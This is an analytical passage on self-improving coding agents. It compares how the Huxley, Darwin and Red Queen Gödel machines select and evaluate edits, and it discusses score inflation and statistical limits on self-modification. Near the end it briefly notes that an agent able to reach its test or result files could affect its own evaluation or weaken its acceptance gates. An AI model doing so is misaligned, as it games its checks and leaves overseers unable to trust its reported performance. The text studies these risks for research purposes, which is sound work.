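
The system cannot observe searches that have not happened, so it estimates CMP from the tests it has already run:

estimate(a) = tests that a and its descendants passed ÷ tests that they took.

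Here is a small example with two agents, A and B, that have two children each.

| Agent | Tests taken | Tests passed | Own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| A's first child | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| A's second child | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| B | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| B's first child | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| B's second child | 70 | 42 | 60% |

A scores ten points higher than B, so the Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A as a parent. But A's clade has passed 47 of 100 tests and B's has passed 76 of 150, which gives estimates of 47% and about 51%. By this measure B is the better agent to edit again.

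The result depends on how the system distributes its tests. CMP concerns the best agent a clade will produce, whereas the estimate is an average over all the agents in it. If B's second child had taken only 20 tests and passed 12, its own score would still be 60%, but B's clade would have passed 46 of 100 and A would rank higher. Wang and colleagues therefore give more tests to agents that are doing well, which moves the average closer to the best agent's score.

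The estimate also works only if there are descendants. Before A and B had any children, their estimates were their own scores, and A looked better.

To choose an agent to edit, the system draws a random number for each one from a distribution that is centred near its estimate and narrows as tests accumulate. It edits the agent with the highest draw, so a clade with few tests is still chosen occasionally. The system uses a similar draw, based only on each agent's own results, to choose which agent to test next. It creates a new agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. That allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

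### What an oracle for descendants would provide

Wang and colleagues connect CMP to the Gödel machine with a theorem. If an oracle reported the true CMP of any agent, a program could use it to make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes a much simpler setting than Schmidhuber's:

- Only the final agent's score counts, and there are no rewards along the way.
- Tests are repeatable, so the expected result does not depend on when a test takes place or what happened before it.
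- The budget is finite and known. Each rewrite costs exactly one unit, and proofs cost nothing.
- The machine has a complete set of axioms and full knowledge of the utility function.

In this setting, the machine is given a parent, its newest child and the remaining budget. It selects one of the two, which then produces another child, and at the end it keeps one of the last pair. Once the machine has selected an agent, every agent it can still reach belongs to that agent's clade. The selected agent's CMP therefore equals the final score the machine can expect after selecting it. The oracle supplies the CMP of both candidates, and the machine selects the one with the higher CMP, or the parent if they tie.

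The oracle's values must be calculated on the assumption that the machine will keep following the oracle. A finite budget keeps this from being circular. When no rewrites remain, the machine keeps the agent with the higher score. This determines the values with one rewrite left, which determine the values with two left, and so on.

The assumptions remove most of what made Schmidhuber's original problem hard, such as the computation needed to search for proofs. The theorem also concerns the true CMP, so it gives a reason to estimate that quantity but no guarantee for a system that works with an average of past test results.

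### Two tasks out of sixty

Wang and colleagues checked the estimate against the best score that any of an agent's descendants had reached by the end of the search. To avoid circularity, they left the agent's own results and the branch with the best descendant out of the estimate. They also compared that best score with the agent's own score, which guides both the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, a self-improving coding agent that always edits the best version so far.

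When agents with more tests counted for more, the clade estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with the best descendant's score on 60 SWE-bench tasks. The correlation for the agent's own score was 0.44 in SICA and 0.29 in the Darwin Gödel Machine. On Polyglot, the three correlations were 0.63, 0.27 and 0.38. With equal weights, the clade estimate's lead on SWE-bench was smaller, with correlations of 0.51, 0.44 and 0.41. The comparison also favors the clade estimate because it uses the results of other descendants, while an agent's own score is available before it has any descendants.

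Wang and colleagues then gave each system 800 tests and the same starting agent, which scored 40% on the SWE-bench tasks and 20.3% on Polyglot.

| System | Best agent, SWE-bench | CPU-hours | Best agent, Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

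The experiments cost about $5,000 in total. On 60 tasks, the difference between 53.3% and 56.7% is two tasks, which could easily be chance. The savings in time are much larger, but they come partly from running tests and edits in parallel instead of waiting for each child's results. The comparison therefore does not isolate the benefit of the clade estimate.

A longer search used 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and raised the score of an agent running on the model GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the new agent on SWE-bench Lite, leaving out the 93 tasks that appear in both sets. On the 207 unseen tasks, it scored 40.1%, solving 11 more than its first ancestor, which scored 34.8%. SWE-agent, the leading system designed by people, scored 39.6% with the same model, solving one task fewer than the new agent.

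This supports the claim that the search found an agent about as good as one that people designed. With the larger model GPT-5, the new agent scored 48.8% on the unseen tasks, and the best officially checked entry scored 48.3%. That entry used a different model, so this second comparison is weak evidence of which agent has the better design.

### Do the edits repair the failures behind them?

A rising score does not show how much of the progress comes from well-aimed rewrites and how much from discarding bad ones. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) separated the two in the Darwin Gödel Machine. When that system bases a rewrite on a failed task, it picks the task at random from the parent's failures. If the failure directs the rewrite, the child should solve that task more often than the parent's other failed tasks.

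The public logs contained 145 usable rewrites, and 12 of them repaired the task that prompted them. If the choice of task made no difference, 16.4 repairs would be expected. The repair rate was 8.3% for the chosen tasks and 11.6% for the other tasks the parent had failed. The 95% interval for the difference (chosen minus other) runs from −8.2 to +2.0 points, so a small benefit remains possible. The test would have detected a benefit of eight points with a probability of about 0.89.

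The feedback may still have been useful. If one fault causes all of an agent's failures, repairing it helps every failed task equally and the test detects no difference. The Darwin Gödel Machine also prompts for general improvements. Early in one run, three different failures led to the same proposal, which was to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files.

Individual rewrites helped little on average. In the main SWE-bench run, a typical rewrite fixed about 7 tasks and broke about 6, out of 58. Rong He tested whether selection could still produce the observed progress by simulating the search with rewrites whose true effects averaged zero. The median best score in these simulations was 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. Selection among changes with no average benefit is therefore enough to explain the rise, but the simulation took its spread of effects from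 the same run and does not prove that the rise happened this way.

Self-editing did have one measurable advantage. On SWE-bench, 49% of rewrites produced a working agent when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the first agent did all the editing. The first agent's rate fell from 42% in the first half of the run to 23% in the second as its descendants changed, while the rate for agents that edited themselves rose from 43% to 55%. But better agents' edits did not raise the score by more, which is some evidence against the assumption that coding ability carries over to self-improvement.

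A rewrite can also fix the error it targets and still lower overall performance. In a controlled experiment, a small language model revised its own written instructions after seeing a question it had got wrong, along with the correct answer. When the original instructions were sound, 14 of 27 revisions corrected the model's answer to the question shown, about twice as many as expected by chance. Yet the average score over all 180 questions dropped by 19 points, because the revisions led the model to get many questions wrong that it had previously got right. When the instructions contained planted errors, so that many failures had the same cause, revisions raised the score by an average of 5.4 points.

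### How selection inflates scores

Choosing the best of many noisy scores favours lucky programs. Suppose 80 agents are equally good, but their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, Rong He's rough estimate of the noise in a single SWE-bench evaluation. The highest score will then be about eight points too high on average. This error grows with the number of candidates, but running more tests on each candidate reduces it.

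The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on Polyglot fit this pattern. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks that the search used to compare agents, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The two sets were about equally hard for the first agent, but the selected agent scored over seven points lower on the full benchmark. Luck may not be the only reason, since the agent may also have adapted to the smaller set.

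The order in which tests finish can also create a bias. The Huxley-Gödel Machine runs many tests at once, and easy tasks usually finish first. Wang and colleagues noticed that many agents passed all of their first ten tasks and then did much worse. The bias had nearly disappeared after 50 tests.

Testing on fresh tasks corrects an inflated score, as long as the search does not then use those tasks to select rewrites. It does not correct a flaw that the old and new tasks share, such as a time limit that hides a decline in the true score.

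### Rewrites that outrun the evidence

Selection also becomes less reliable as rewrites widen the range of programs an agent might become. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study a learner that predicts labels for examples and can change the family of predictors it chooses from. It makes a change only if it can prove that doing so immediately raises its utility, as calculated from a finite sample. Even a valid proof may give no information about how well the learner will predict labels for new examples.

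In one illustration, the examples are points on a line labelled + or −, and the learner predicts each label from the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 9 can reproduce any labelling of ten points, even a random one. A learner that raises the degree whenever this improves the fit will eventually match ten examples perfectly, but it may have learned nothing that helps it predict the label of a new point.

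The usual measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which a family can produce every possible labelling. It is 10 for polynomials of degree up to 9. Wang, Dorchen and Jin call a family learnable if some fixed number of examples is enough to get close to its best predictor with high probability, whatever distribution the examples come from. They prove that learnability survives self-modification if and only if the VC dimension of all reachable families *combined* is finite.

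Limiting the VC dimension of each family separately is not enough. A family with a single predictor has a VC dimension of 0, but a learner that can switch to any such family can reach every predictor.

The proof applies a classical theorem to the combined family. The new part is choosing to control that family. Wang, Dorchen and Jin also describe how a learner can destroy its own ability to learn by accepting one enlargement after another. That result assumes a utility function with an explicit bonus for flexibility, which few designers would want, but they point out that any rule that permits such enlargements without a cap can cross the boundary.

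Their remedy is to accept a rewrite only if it passes two tests. The first requires the new family of predictors to stay within a fixed, larger family whose VC dimension is at most K. The second requires the error on a separate set of validation examples to fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the most by which the measured error of any predictor in the larger family is likely to differ from its true error. The measured errors before and after the rewrite can each be off by ε, so the true error falls by at least τ. If the learner starts with an error of 0.40, the lowest achievable error is 0.10 and τ is 0.02, it can accept at most 15 rewrites. It can reuse the same validation examples for every rewrite, as long as the designers fix the larger family and the thresholds before looking at the examples.

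For agents that rewrite code, this guarantee requires a very large number of test tasks. If we cap the editable code at one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, there are about 2^8000 possible programs, and the VC dimension can be as high as 8,000. To be confident that every program's measured error is within five points of its true error, we would need more than a million test tasks under the standard bounds, while SWE-bench Verified has 500.

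These bounds allow for the worst possible distribution and assume that test and future examples come independently from the same source. Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that large neural networks often generalize far better than such bounds predict. Self-modifying agents may do so too, but their test scores alone can't guarantee it.

### Who evaluates the evaluator?

The two gates protect a learner only if it cannot weaken them. Wang, Dorchen and Jin suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every change to a gate to pass a further gate. The last option leads to a regress, which they do not claim to solve. The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel machines avoid this regress because their agents cannot change the selection rules.

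A program can still affect its own evaluation if it can access its test or result files. It can also do so by accident. In Rong He's experiment with written instructions, more than half of the broken answers were wrong only in form, for example because a revision changed the required format or let the answers exceed the length limit. In a second study, he moved the format rules out of the editable text. Revisions of the sound instructions then lowered the score on unseen questions by at most one point on average. The second study also differed in other details, so moving the format rules may not explain the whole difference.

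In a July 2026 post about their Red Queen Gödel Machine, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues report that their searches stalled under a fixed evaluation because all the candidates eventually looked about equally good. Their system therefore improves its evaluators along with the agents. It keeps the evaluators fixed for a period, then compares each one with potential replacements on a set of examples with known answers. A replacement takes over only if a cautious estimate of its accuracy is higher than the current evaluator's.

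The system then deletes every score the old evaluator gave. When the researchers kept the old scores in a control experiment, a new evaluator hardly changed the ranking. Deleting the old scores means retesting many agents, so the system replaces the evaluator less often as the search goes on. If it does so after 1, 2, 4, 8 tests and so on, repeating all the earlier tests each time adds about 1,000 tests to a 1,000-test search. Replacing the evaluator after every test would add about 500,000.

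The largest gains came in writing research papers, which no simple test can grade. A panel of four automated reviewers accepted an average of 38.8% of the papers from one of the new system's agents, compared with 21.8% for an agent that had developed under a fixed evaluator. But the size of the gain depends heavily on the reviewer, since one accepted 5% of the best agent's papers and another accepted 86%. In writing mathematical proofs, the best new agent had the highest average mark, but a system designed by hand produced more proofs with full marks. Iacob and colleagues describe these as early results from short searches.

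Their regress stops at the examples with known answers, which the agents cannot change. This keeps the evaluators from drifting but limits them to what those examples can measure. Iacob and colleagues want to add other goals and keep the examples only as a safeguard. In a first attempt, they rewarded a reviewer for rejecting machine-written papers that its predecessor had accepted, because earlier reviewers had accepted machine-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human ones. The new reviewer stayed about as accurate on the known examples but was stricter with machine-written work. The known examples could not show whether the extra strictness was right, so people had to decide that it was a goal worth adding.
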